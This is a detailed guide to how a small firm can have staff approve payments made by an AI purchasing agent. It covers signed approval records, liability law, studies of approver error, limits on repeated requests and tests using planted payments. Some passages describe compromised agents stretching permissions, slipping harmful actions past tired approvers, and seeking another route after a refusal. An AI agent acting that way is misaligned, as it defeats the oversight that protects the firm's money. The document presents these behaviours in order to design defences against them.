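| The approval covers a session and not one payment | The link between the approval and the payment |
| The agent writes the text on the screen | The link between what the person agreed to and the payment, although the signature still covers the real one |
| The service doesn't mark approvals as used | Single use, and nothing else |
| The phone and the service share one secret key | Proof to outsiders, and nothing else |

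A passkey makes better evidence than a shared secret (last row). Anyone who can check a shared-key code can also produce one, so the bank could have created the approval itself.

The model leaves out expiry times. Each request's identifier prevents an approval from being reused, but the proof does not rule out an approval that arrives a day late. The firm can check whether late approvals are rejected by letting a small test request expire and then trying to approve it.

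### When the amount changes after approval

Suppose the approver agrees to €480 and Nordhafen then raises the price to €495. For remote payments whose exact amount is known in advance, the European Banking Authority requires the final amount to equal the one the payer agreed to. This rule covers payment for a fixed-price order of boxes, so the service should cancel the old approval before sending a new request that shows both prices. Otherwise, both payments could go out, for a total of €975.

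A price cut to €465 also changes the amount, so it needs a new approval as well.

If the approval also serves as the bank's authentication, the law allows no tolerance on a fixed price, so an extra €15 requires a new approval. This is true even though, by the firm's formula, the check costs about 60 cents and prevents an expected loss of only 12 cents. A tolerance of about 3% on two new suppliers a month would put only about €30 at risk. It is better to prevent the change by having the agent ask the supplier to guarantee the price until the request expires, as a merchant does in AP2 by signing the checkout.

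Some card payments, such as those for hotels and fuel, have no final amount when the customer agrees to them, so the approver signs a maximum. The European Banking Authority allows a final charge up to that maximum to go through without another authentication. If the charge is higher, the bank must authenticate the payer again or decline it. Both rules apply whether or not the bank blocks the money in the meantime.

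The European Banking Federation had proposed allowing increases that the customer could reasonably expect. It gave the example of a supermarket that weighs the groceries at four in the morning, when the customer is asleep and can't confirm a slightly higher total. The authority kept the upper limit firm, which suits an agent's principal well because a program can't test what a customer could "reasonably expect".

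For a hotel stay priced at €480 plus breakfast and local tax, the firm could approve "up to €540". If the final bill is €512, the payment goes through and the service returns the remaining €28 to the agent's budget. If the bill is €560, the service blocks the payment. The hotel can charge any amount up to the maximum without further approval, so the firm should base the maximum on the booking rather than routinely adding 50%. The service should also release any money still reserved on a fixed date after checkout. If the firm pays by bank transfer, it doesn't need a maximum because it can wait for the final invoice.

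**Foreign currency.** If Nordhafen had invoiced $528, the payment would cost €480 at $1.10 to the euro. If the rate falls to $1.08 before the payment leaves, it will cost about €489. The approver should sign both the dollar amount, which is fixed, and a ceiling in euros. A ceiling of €490 allows the payment at $1.08 but stops it if the euro falls to $1.07. If the payment service guarantees an exchange rate for a few minutes, it can tie the approval to the exact euro amount and let the approval expire with the guarantee.

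### Retries, refusals and silence

The payment service should mark an approval as used before sending the payment, so that a payment that times out doesn't go through twice. Only the service may retry, using the same identifier so that the network can recognize a duplicate. If the network confirms that the payment failed permanently, a new attempt needs a new approval.

Binding an approval to one payment doesn't prevent a different kind of duplicate, in which the agent no longer has a record of paying invoice 1187 and submits it again. The second request has a new identifier, and a person could approve it in good faith. The service has to compare the recipient, amount and invoice number with those of earlier payments. If only some of them match, it should show the person the earlier payment on the screen and ask whether to proceed.

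A refusal should close the request permanently. The agent needs to be told that someone refused, or it may treat the failure as a technical fault and keep trying. Giving a reason also helps, and a short fixed list ("wrong amount", "unknown supplier", "not ordered") is enough.

The refusal applies only to this payment, not to all future payments to the supplier. But if the agent then requests €479 for the same boxes, the new request should show that someone refused a similar one an hour earlier. Otherwise a second approver, or the same one in a hurry, might reverse the first decision without realising it.

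If the person doesn't answer, that counts as a refusal. The request should expire when the supplier's offer does, or at the service's own time limit if that comes sooner. Once Nordhafen's offer lapses, the agent can ask for a new one. Extending the old request would mean paying on terms the supplier may no longer honor.

The cost of a lapse depends on the offer. The firm makes about 24 first payments a year, and an approver who is away one working day in ten would miss two or three. The firm would lose about €115 a year if each lapse forfeited a 10% discount on a €480 order, but almost nothing if the supplier renewed the offer the next morning.

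A deputy approver is justified in the first case, and whenever waiting does real damage, for instance if a shipment can't leave the port until someone pays the customs charge. The deputy should meet some conditions:

- The firm appointed and enrolled the deputy beforehand, with authority to approve payments of this size.
- The payment service forwards the request after a fixed time, for example two hours. The agent can't choose whom to ask, or it might settle on whoever says yes most often.
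- A refusal by either person closes the request for both.
- Where the firm requires two people, a deputy can replace an absent one but can't act as both.

The deadline also deserves some suspicion, because "the discount ends at noon" is a claim by the agent or the supplier, and people who commit invoice fraud often create urgency. A deadline can justify asking the deputy sooner, but it never justifies paying without an answer.

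### Permission for similar payments

If each approval covers only one payment, the firm has to approve next month's payment to Nordhafen separately, unless it grants a longer permission. ASU's "allow similar" box lets the firm grant one in the same step as approving the payment. The gateway itself writes the permission from the payment on the screen and includes the permission's hash in what the passkey signs. Only the amount, up to a cap, and short free text such as a message may vary, so the recipient always stays the same.

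The table shows how often a compromised agent managed to stretch an earlier permission to something the user hadn't wanted.

| Simulated approver | Without "allow similar" | With "allow similar" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main details, misses some changes | 20% | 0% |
| Approves 30% of requests without reading | 30% | 70% |

With the permission in place, software compares the recipient exactly, so the check no longer depends on a person who can misread even when paying attention. But a careless approver can let several bad payments through with a single tick.

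The two rows give a rough break-even point. If a share s of the firm's decisions are careless, the failure rate is 0.7s with the option and 0.2(1 − s) + 0.3s without it. The two rates are equal when s is one third, so the option would help a firm whose approver behaves as in the first row more than two thirds of the time. However, the researchers chose the underlying error rates, so the break-even point illustrates the trade-off, but a real firm can't use it to determine which side it is on.

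Letting one approval cover similar later payments would save this firm little. If Nordhafen sends a €480 invoice every month, approving the other eleven separately costs about €6.60 a year in staff time, and a person sees another €5,280 before it is paid. The firm can already get the same convenience, more slowly, by adding the supplier to the recipient list with a starting cap. It makes sense to offer that as a separate decision after the first delivery has arrived, and to leave any "allow similar" box off the screen for first payments.

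This kind of permission is more useful for a short series of payments that the approver can see in full, such as three part-payments of €160 for one order. The approver can then sign the recipient, the number of payments, the total and the last date.

### What the signed record proves

Suppose the boxes never arrive and the firm tells its bank that nobody approved the payment. The bank produces the record, the signature and the approver's public key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature without contacting the payment service. ASU does this in less than a millisecond.

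If everything matches, the approver's key signed this exact record and the record hasn't changed since. The match doesn't prove that the right person touched the sensor, because that depends on who enrolled the phone and whose fingerprints it accepts. It also doesn't prove that the person saw the payment, because that depends on the screen displaying it accurately.

In a dispute, AP2's rules require recalculating the checkout's hash and checking that each signed receipt belongs to its mandate. If both checks pass, the records count under AP2 as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. Kodathala and colleagues count the signature as evidence of what the user saw only on the assumption that the page displayed the payment correctly. Their more cautious reading is better, because a passkey signature doesn't verify what the screen showed.

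A signature cannot show that the approver read the screen, understood it or acted without pressure. The careless approver in the simulations would leave records just as valid as the attentive one's. A good record protects the firm against a payment that nobody approved, but it also makes a payment very hard to disown, even if someone approved it in two seconds.

For the evidence to be useful a year later, the service must keep the full payment record as well as the signature, because a hash can't be turned back into a payment. It should also keep the text it displayed, the reason the payment stopped, the approver's enrolment and the result of the payment. It should keep refusals and expired requests too, because they can show that the firm does turn payments down.

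ASU links each log entry to the one before it, so an outsider who changes an old entry breaks the chain. The operator holds the key and could still change an entry and rebuild the chain. If the firm downloads a copy every month, neither it nor the operator can rewrite the history unnoticed.

### Who bears the loss

The law asks first whether the payer authorized the payment, and an approval given by mistake is normally still an approval. The broad position for a bank transfer that the payer later regrets is this:

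| | Someone at the firm approved the payment | The agent paid within its limits without asking |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The firm | Probably the firm, if its contract treats the limits as consent |
| UK | The firm, unless it was the victim of a scam that banks must reimburse | Probably the firm, and it is unclear whether the scam rules cover a deceived agent |
| US | The firm | The firm, in most cases, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure |

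Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to AI agents, so the right-hand column is a reading of laws written for people.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, in force since 2018, obliges a bank to refund payments that the payer did not authorize. Authorization means consent in the form that the payer and the bank agreed, and it can cover a series of payments. A firm that signs limits for its agent has probably consented to any payment within them. If the bank lets through a payment that breaks the limits, the firm has a good argument that it never consented.

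The directive also provides that a bank's record that someone used the payer's credentials doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorized the payment. But a bank may exclude this protection in its contracts with businesses, except where a country treats very small firms like consumers. The four-person firm should check whether it has this protection.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

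Banks must still refund unauthorized payments by the end of the next business day, unless they have objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. According to the law firm Freshfields, they may in some cases defer a refund for up to 15 business days.

The main addition is a refund for payments that the customer did approve, after a fraudster had posed as their bank. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes this as a right for consumers, who must report the fraud promptly to both the bank and the police. They lose this right if the bank proves they were grossly negligent. A record of the customer accepting a clearly worded warning in two seconds might become part of that proof.

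The new right would do little for the firm, which is a business and is more likely to lose money to someone posing as a supplier than to someone posing as its bank. The Paypers notes that even for consumers the right excludes investment scams, romance scams and callers posing as police officers.

In the United Kingdom, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 have the same starting point as the European directive. The scam reimbursement scheme that began in October 2024 also applies to domestic transfers, normally up to £85,000. It covers consumers, charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, so a British firm of four people could qualify. It doesn't cover ordinary disputes with a real supplier over late or faulty goods, and a grossly negligent victim can lose the claim.

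If the firm's approver believed a forged Nordhafen invoice, the reimbursement scheme might cover the payment. If the agent alone accepted the invoice and paid €80 within its limits, the firm would have to argue that deceiving its software amounts to deceiving the firm. The scheme's terms may also change. Legal 500's *Global Payment Matters* (2026) lists an evaluation of the scheme and a consultation on modernizing payment services among recent British developments.

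In the United States, consumers and businesses come under different laws. For consumers, Regulation E limits losses from unauthorized electronic transfers. The limit doesn't apply if the consumer gave someone access to the account and that person made the transfer, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If courts treat an AI agent like such a person, the consumer bears the losses from its mistakes.

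Business transfers mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. If the bank and the firm agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm is generally bound even by an order that nobody there authorized. The firm can avoid being bound only by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who gained access through its own systems. That would be hard to prove if the order came from an agent the firm had installed itself.

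Cards have their own rules in all three places, and they are often the safer way to pay an unknown supplier because the payer can dispute the charge.

Because the law leaves so much to the parties' agreement, the firm's contract with its payment service should include three terms. First, the spending limits and recipient list define what the firm has consented to. Second, a payment outside them counts as unauthorized unless the service can produce a signed approval for that payment. Third, the service bears the loss if it executes anything other than the record it displayed.

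## Keeping approvals careful, and testing whether they are

An approval binds the firm even if the approver never read the screen, so the firm needs to check how carefully its people decide. It will learn little from experience, because wrong payments are rare. Suppose the payment service sends twelve requests a month about recipients its rule treats as new. Two are suppliers the firm has never paid, and the other ten are lapsed entries, changed accounts and unfamiliar marketplace sellers. If 1 in 100 of these payments is wrong, a wrong one appears about every eight months. An approver who always tapped "approve" without looking would be right 99% of the time, and the firm might not notice for a year.

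The firm's thresholds are based on the assumption that a person stops 80% of wrong payments when the service prompts for approval. Experiments with people suggest that this rate is achievable but optimistic.

### How often people approve something wrong

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, studied a situation close to the firm's. They had people make transfers through a simulated online bank, which texted each customer the destination account number and a one-time code to copy into its website. In some transfers, the account number in the message was not the one the customer had intended. Customers still confirmed 21% of these transfers when five or more digits differed, and 61% when only one did, according to Electronic Payments International's *SMS password security*.

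People therefore stopped 79% of the obvious changes and 39% of the subtle ones, close to the 80% and 40% in the firm's threshold table. The higher figure is more relevant to bank transfers in Europe, because an IBAN's check digits expose any single wrong digit. But the customers in the experiment knew which account they wanted to pay, whereas the firm's approver has never seen Nordhafen's account number and can only compare it with an invoice, which may be forged.

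Customers could also copy the code without looking at the account number. People did better in Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, where their only task was to compare codes. The 1,047 participants saw one security code on a business card and another on a phone, and said whether they matched. Each person made 40 comparisons that counted, four of which contained an altered code. The beginning and end of the code were left unchanged because people check those parts first.

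| How the code was written | Altered codes missed | Median time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits and the letters A to F) | 10.4% | 10.0 seconds |
| Digits only | 6.3% | 9.5 seconds |
| Unrelated common words | 5.8% | 7.3 seconds |
| Complete sentences | 3.0% | 10.7 seconds |

A German IBAN is nearly all digits, so the second row is the closest match, although the codes in the study were much longer. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, a study with 162 participants, errors and comparison times both rose as the numbers got longer. People miss some differences even when they know that comparing is their only job, which supports leaving the comparison to the payment service wherever possible.

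Neither of these earlier experiments involved an AI agent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made twelve decisions using one of four approval screens. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions, often in a way that was visible only from the agent's earlier actions.

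| What the screen showed | Wrong actions approved | Good actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

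Showing more information helped considerably. Rearranging it may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. With 20 people per screen, all the percentages are rough.

Wrongful refusals rose as wrong approvals fell. The firm assumed that an approver refuses 1 good payment in 100, but the volunteers with the best screen refused 14 in 100. If the firm's approvers performed like them, the threshold for asking about a payment would rise from €75 to about €250 for a new recipient, and from €1,500 to about €5,000 for a known one. Asking about the €480 payment would still be worthwhile. The volunteers probably refused more than the firm's staff would, because half the payments they saw were wrong.

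As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study of how carefully people approve an agent's real payments. The closest is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Nobody had asked for seven of these actions, two of which were purchases (travel insurance for $12 and an airport lounge pass for $25).

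| Who decided when to ask | Average number of requests | Approved the insurance | Approved the lounge pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18.0 | 12 of 34 people (35%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| A language model | 10.0 | 22 of 44 (50%) | 17 of 44 (39%) |
| The person, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 19 of 31 (61%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

The people who received the most requests approved the fewest unwanted purchases, the opposite of what we would expect from approval fatigue. Perhaps people who had set their own rules felt that the important checking was already done. Yan compared whole designs and did not isolate the reason.

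The comparison also has weaknesses. The last row covers only people whose rule required the agent to ask before spending, and some participants joined that group without random assignment. The session took about eleven minutes, which is too short to show the effect of weeks of routine. Some people may also have wanted the insurance, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake.

People want agents to ask before spending money. Of the 35 participants who set rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, had fifteen people judge how far a shopping agent could go in 270 cases, and the most common answer was that it should confirm first. A firm that followed these preferences would send its staff many requests, but the preferences don't show how carefully staff would answer those requests.

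### Rare errors and familiar requests

All these experiments included far more wrong cases than the firm will see. In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and 30% when they appeared in only 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

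Searching an image is different from reading a payment request, so the firm can't just multiply its miss rate by four. But the firm's assumed error rate of 1 in 100 matches that of the harder condition in that experiment. Similarly, Dechand and colleagues found in a trial run that people who encountered altered codes more often were better at detecting them. The miss rates in the tables above are therefore more likely too low for the firm than too high.

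Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, whereas the effect Wolfe and colleagues measured comes from how few of them are wrong. Much of the evidence on fatigue with AI agents comes from software work, where an agent may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports about agents that work with people's files, and the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases people had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

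Twelve requests a month is about one every other working day. At that rate, fatigue is probably a smaller risk than approvers coming to expect that every payment is fine. Cutting the requests to six would make wrong payments more common among those that remain only if the firm dropped the safest ones.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated fatigue to see which payments and other actions an agent should have to ask about. In their model, each request in a session of ten tasks made the approver more likely to approve the next one. They then measured how often a compromised agent got a harmful action through:

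- When it had to ask about everything, it succeeded in 35% of sessions.
- When it had to ask only about amounts and new recipients, it succeeded in 31%.
- When it never had to ask, it succeeded in 62%.

The four-point gap between the first two policies is no reason to prefer one of them, because the researchers chose the fatigue parameters and different values change the ranking. If people in the model tired more slowly, asking about everything could perform better.

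Of the 31 percentage points of failures under the selective policy, 25 came from actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone, and only about 6 came from the approver's mistakes. The firm therefore has to look for wrong payments that never led to a request, as well as checking its approvals.

### Repeated requests

If an agent can ask again after a refusal, each new request is another chance for the approver to allow a wrong payment by mistake. Suppose the approver approves one wrong payment in five. The chance that a wrong payment has gone through is then 20% after one request, 36% after two, 49% after three and 89% after ten.

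ASU limits repeated requests. It allows one open request per session and three per user, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. In the simulations, repeated requests always succeeded without these limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them, roughly the rate expected for three tries. Kodathala and colleagues also examined seven existing agent frameworks and found that none limited repeated requests within a run.

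The firm can be stricter because it gets so few requests. After a single refusal, the payment service could stop accepting new requests from the agent until someone at the firm has looked into the refusal. Routine payments within the limits would continue. If approvers wrongly refuse 1 good payment in 100, this would cause one or two needless interruptions a year. At the 14% error rate that Hossain and colleagues measured, it would cause about twenty, and the firm would do better to wait for a second refusal.

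The rule should cover any new request, not just one that resembles the refused payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to finish a task after someone denies them permission. A purchasing agent, for example, could order the same boxes from a different unknown supplier.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence is mixed on whether fewer requests would make approvals more careful. Practitioners blame frequent prompts for their own carelessness, but Yan's participants were most cautious when they had to approve everything. The firm should drop requests that are almost never worth refusing and keep the rest. If most of its requests concern lapsed entries for suppliers it has used for years, it could let entries last 18 months instead of 12.

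**Grouping.** The payment service could collect non-urgent requests and send them at a fixed time, so that nobody has to answer one in the middle of a phone call. None of the studies above tested this, and in the simulated fatigue model several requests in a row made the approver less careful. Each payment should keep its own screen and approval. With twelve requests a month, most groups would contain a single payment anyway.

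Dechand and colleagues also tested grouping characters, as a display might do with an account number. In this further experiment with 400 people, splitting a code into blocks of four saved about two and a half seconds per comparison but made no measurable difference to accuracy.

Some login systems use number matching, in which the user reads a number on one screen and enters it on another. This can stop a person from approving a login that someone else started. It helps less with a payment agent, because the agent starts every request and may control the other screen. Entering the right number would show that the approver read the number, but not that they looked at the supplier.

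**Typing part of the recipient's details.** In the bank experiment, customers handled the code carefully because they had to copy it, but many overlooked the account number because they didn't have to copy that. The payment service can therefore require the approver to enter the detail that needs checking. For Nordhafen, the approver would type the last six digits of the account number, and software would compare them with the stored payment.

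The digits have to come from somewhere other than the approval screen, or the approver will just copy them back. They also shouldn't come from the invoice the agent used. A contract or a phone call to the supplier would do. No study above measured how many wrong payments this check would stop, but it replaces a comparison by eye with an exact one. Finding the number takes a minute or more, so the check suits changed bank details and larger first payments better than every request.

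**An enforced delay.** The service could disable the approve button for five seconds. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* both report that making people wait or answer more slowly in search experiments did not solve the problem of missed rare targets. A person can wait out the five seconds without reading. The delay would take only twelve minutes of the firm's time a year and may prevent accidental taps, so it does little harm, but the firm shouldn't count on it to make anyone more careful.

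Suppose each payment needs two approvers, and each person misses 20% of wrong payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But some mistakes are shared. If half of each person's misses are payments that nobody could recognize as wrong from the screen, such as those based on a well-made forgery, both will miss about 11%.

Visual search studies also suggest that a second approver may help less than the simple calculation implies. Becker and colleagues report that a second searcher helped in some studies but not in others. In one experiment, two people searching together did not find more of the rare targets. The firm's two approvers should therefore decide separately, without seeing each other's answers, because someone who knows that a colleague has approved may just agree.

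The firm assumes a cost of about €0.60 per request. At that cost, a second approver who cuts the miss rate from 20% to 11% is worthwhile for a payment to a new recipient only if the payment is more than about €675. The Nordhafen payment is smaller, so one approver is enough for it.

**Planted errors.** Adding known errors to the work is the best supported of these remedies. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays. For about half of the students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered among the ordinary ones. The other students saw theirs in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T. After each extra display, the students learned whether there had been a T and where. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary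 displays than they did without the extra ones, and they raised false alarms in at most about 2% of displays.

The benefit depended on planting the right errors. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Airport security already plants targets by projecting images of weapons into scans of real bags. But similar bursts of frequent targets in earlier research also increased false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan.

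### Approvers with disabilities

A measure that makes some approvers more careful can exclude others. An approver who is blind may listen to the screen instead of reading it, and someone with limited hand movement may need longer to enter six digits. Dechand and colleagues studied only text codes, partly because picture codes exclude some people. People can read text aloud or compare it over the phone.

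For the firm's screen, this leads to a few requirements:

- The payment service labels every field in text, so that a screen reader announces "amount" before the figure.
- If a changed account number appears in color, a sentence also names the digits that changed.
- The approver can enter digits by keyboard or voice, and no short countdown cancels the entry.
- Anyone who can't use the fingerprint sensor can authenticate in another way that is just as strong, such as a PIN on the same device.
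- Each approver tries the screen with their own settings before the agent starts work.

The firm should also consider access needs when it reviews answer times. A request that takes 30 seconds to read may take 90 seconds to hear, so someone who answers slowly may still be checking carefully.

### Testing with planted payments

Planted payments also let the firm measure how many errors its approvers miss. The payment service has to run the test, because the firm can't safely send fake requests through the channel that protects its money.

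1. **Agree on the test.** All four people know that some requests will be tests, but not which ones. The results serve to improve the limits and the screen, and nobody loses pay or standing over them.
2. **Choose realistic errors.** The service plants the mistakes the firm actually fears: an established supplier with a changed account number, an amount above the order, a duplicate invoice, a payment without an order, and a supplier whose name belongs to a different account holder.
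3. **Keep the money safe.** The service logs each request as a test before sending it and blocks it from execution. This matters because an approver who misses the error will sign it like any other payment.
4. **Keep the agent out.** The agent neither creates the tests nor sees the results.
5. **Send them at ordinary times.** Tests use the same phone and the same screen as real requests. Five a month, on random days, would make 60 a year.
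6. **Explain straight away.** After the answer, the screen reveals that the request was a test and shows what was wrong.

The 60 tests would cost the firm about €30 a year in staff time. With five planted payments among seventeen requests a month, about 30% of the requests approvers see would be wrong, instead of 1%. The measured miss rate will therefore be lower than the miss rate would be without the tests. As long as the tests continue, approvers should be similarly careful with real payments, because they can't tell which ones are planted. If the firm stops testing after a good year, approvers may become less careful.

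Even a perfect result leaves considerable doubt. Suppose the approvers catch all 60 planted payments. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^60. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible is the one at which that chance drops to 5%:

**(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%**

Even with no misses in 60 tests, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of how high the rate could plausibly be, and works well for 30 or more tests.

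| Tests without a miss | Highest miss rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 (one month) | 45% |
| 15 (one person's share of a year's tests) | 18% |
| 60 (one year) | 5% |
| 300 (five years) | 1% |

If the approvers miss 12 of the 60, the estimate is 20%, but the true rate could be from about 11% to 32%. This uncertainty hardly affects the limits. Over that whole range, the threshold for known recipients stays between about €1,350 and €1,750.

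Comparing two screens takes many more tests. The firm would need about 200 tests with each design to have a good chance of detecting that a new one cut misses from 20% to 10%. That would take the firm almost seven years, but a payment service with a thousand such customers could run the tests in a few days. The service should therefore test the designs and publish the results, while the firm uses its own 60 tests a year to find out whether anyone has stopped reading.

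### What else to measure, and what to change

The miss rate alone could mislead the firm, because an approver who refused everything would score perfectly. Four more measurements help.

The firm can identify wrongful refusals by checking whether it later paid the same supplier for the same goods. There will be only a few refusals, so someone can check each one after a month.

Answer time is easy to record but hard to interpret. The Nordhafen screen takes about half a minute to read, so an approver who typically answers in three seconds can't be reading it. A typical time of thirty seconds doesn't show that the approver is reading, because the phone may have been lying on the desk. The firm shouldn't set a minimum time as a target, or people will just wait until it has passed before answering.

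**Abandoned purchases** include requests that expired, orders the agent gave up on, and things employees bought with their own cards because asking for approval took too long. Only staff can report the purchases made on their own cards.

**Losses that never triggered an approval request** can be found by checking the payments nobody reviewed. Once a month, someone should compare the bank statement with what arrived. The payment service can also test the rule that triggers requests, for instance with a €20 payment to an account that isn't on the list, blocked so that no money moves. If the rule lets the test through without a request, approvers may not see similar real payments either.

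Each result points to a different change. The cut-offs below are starting points for this firm, not established standards.

| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Approvers miss more than about 20% of the planted payments | Improve the screen first. Until that helps, lower the amount one person may approve alone, for example from €3,000 to €1,000. |
| Most of the misses are of one kind, such as changed account numbers | Leave the limits alone. Require typed digits or a phone call for that kind of payment. |
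| Approvers refuse more than about 5% of good payments | Look for confusing text on the screen. If there is none, raise the €1,500 threshold for established suppliers to about €2,500. |
| The typical answer takes less than ten seconds | Find out which requests people answer fastest. If those are nearly always fine, raise the recipient caps that cause them. |
| Purchases often lapse | Leave the limits alone. Allow more time to answer, or appoint a deputy. |
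| One wrong payment to a known supplier went out without a request | Lower that supplier's cap. |
| Many small wrong payments went out without a request | Lower the daily and monthly totals for unreviewed spending. |

The first row is consistent with the threshold formula, even though under the formula a less careful approver is a reason to ask less often. If approvers caught only 60% of wrong payments, the threshold for known recipients would rise from €1,500 to €2,000. That is also the firm's daily limit for unreviewed payments, so a single payment could then use up the whole day's allowance without anyone seeing it. The firm uses the formula to decide which requests are worth a minute of a person's time. When the tests show that people miss many wrong payments, the firm also has to reduce what one missed payment can cost.
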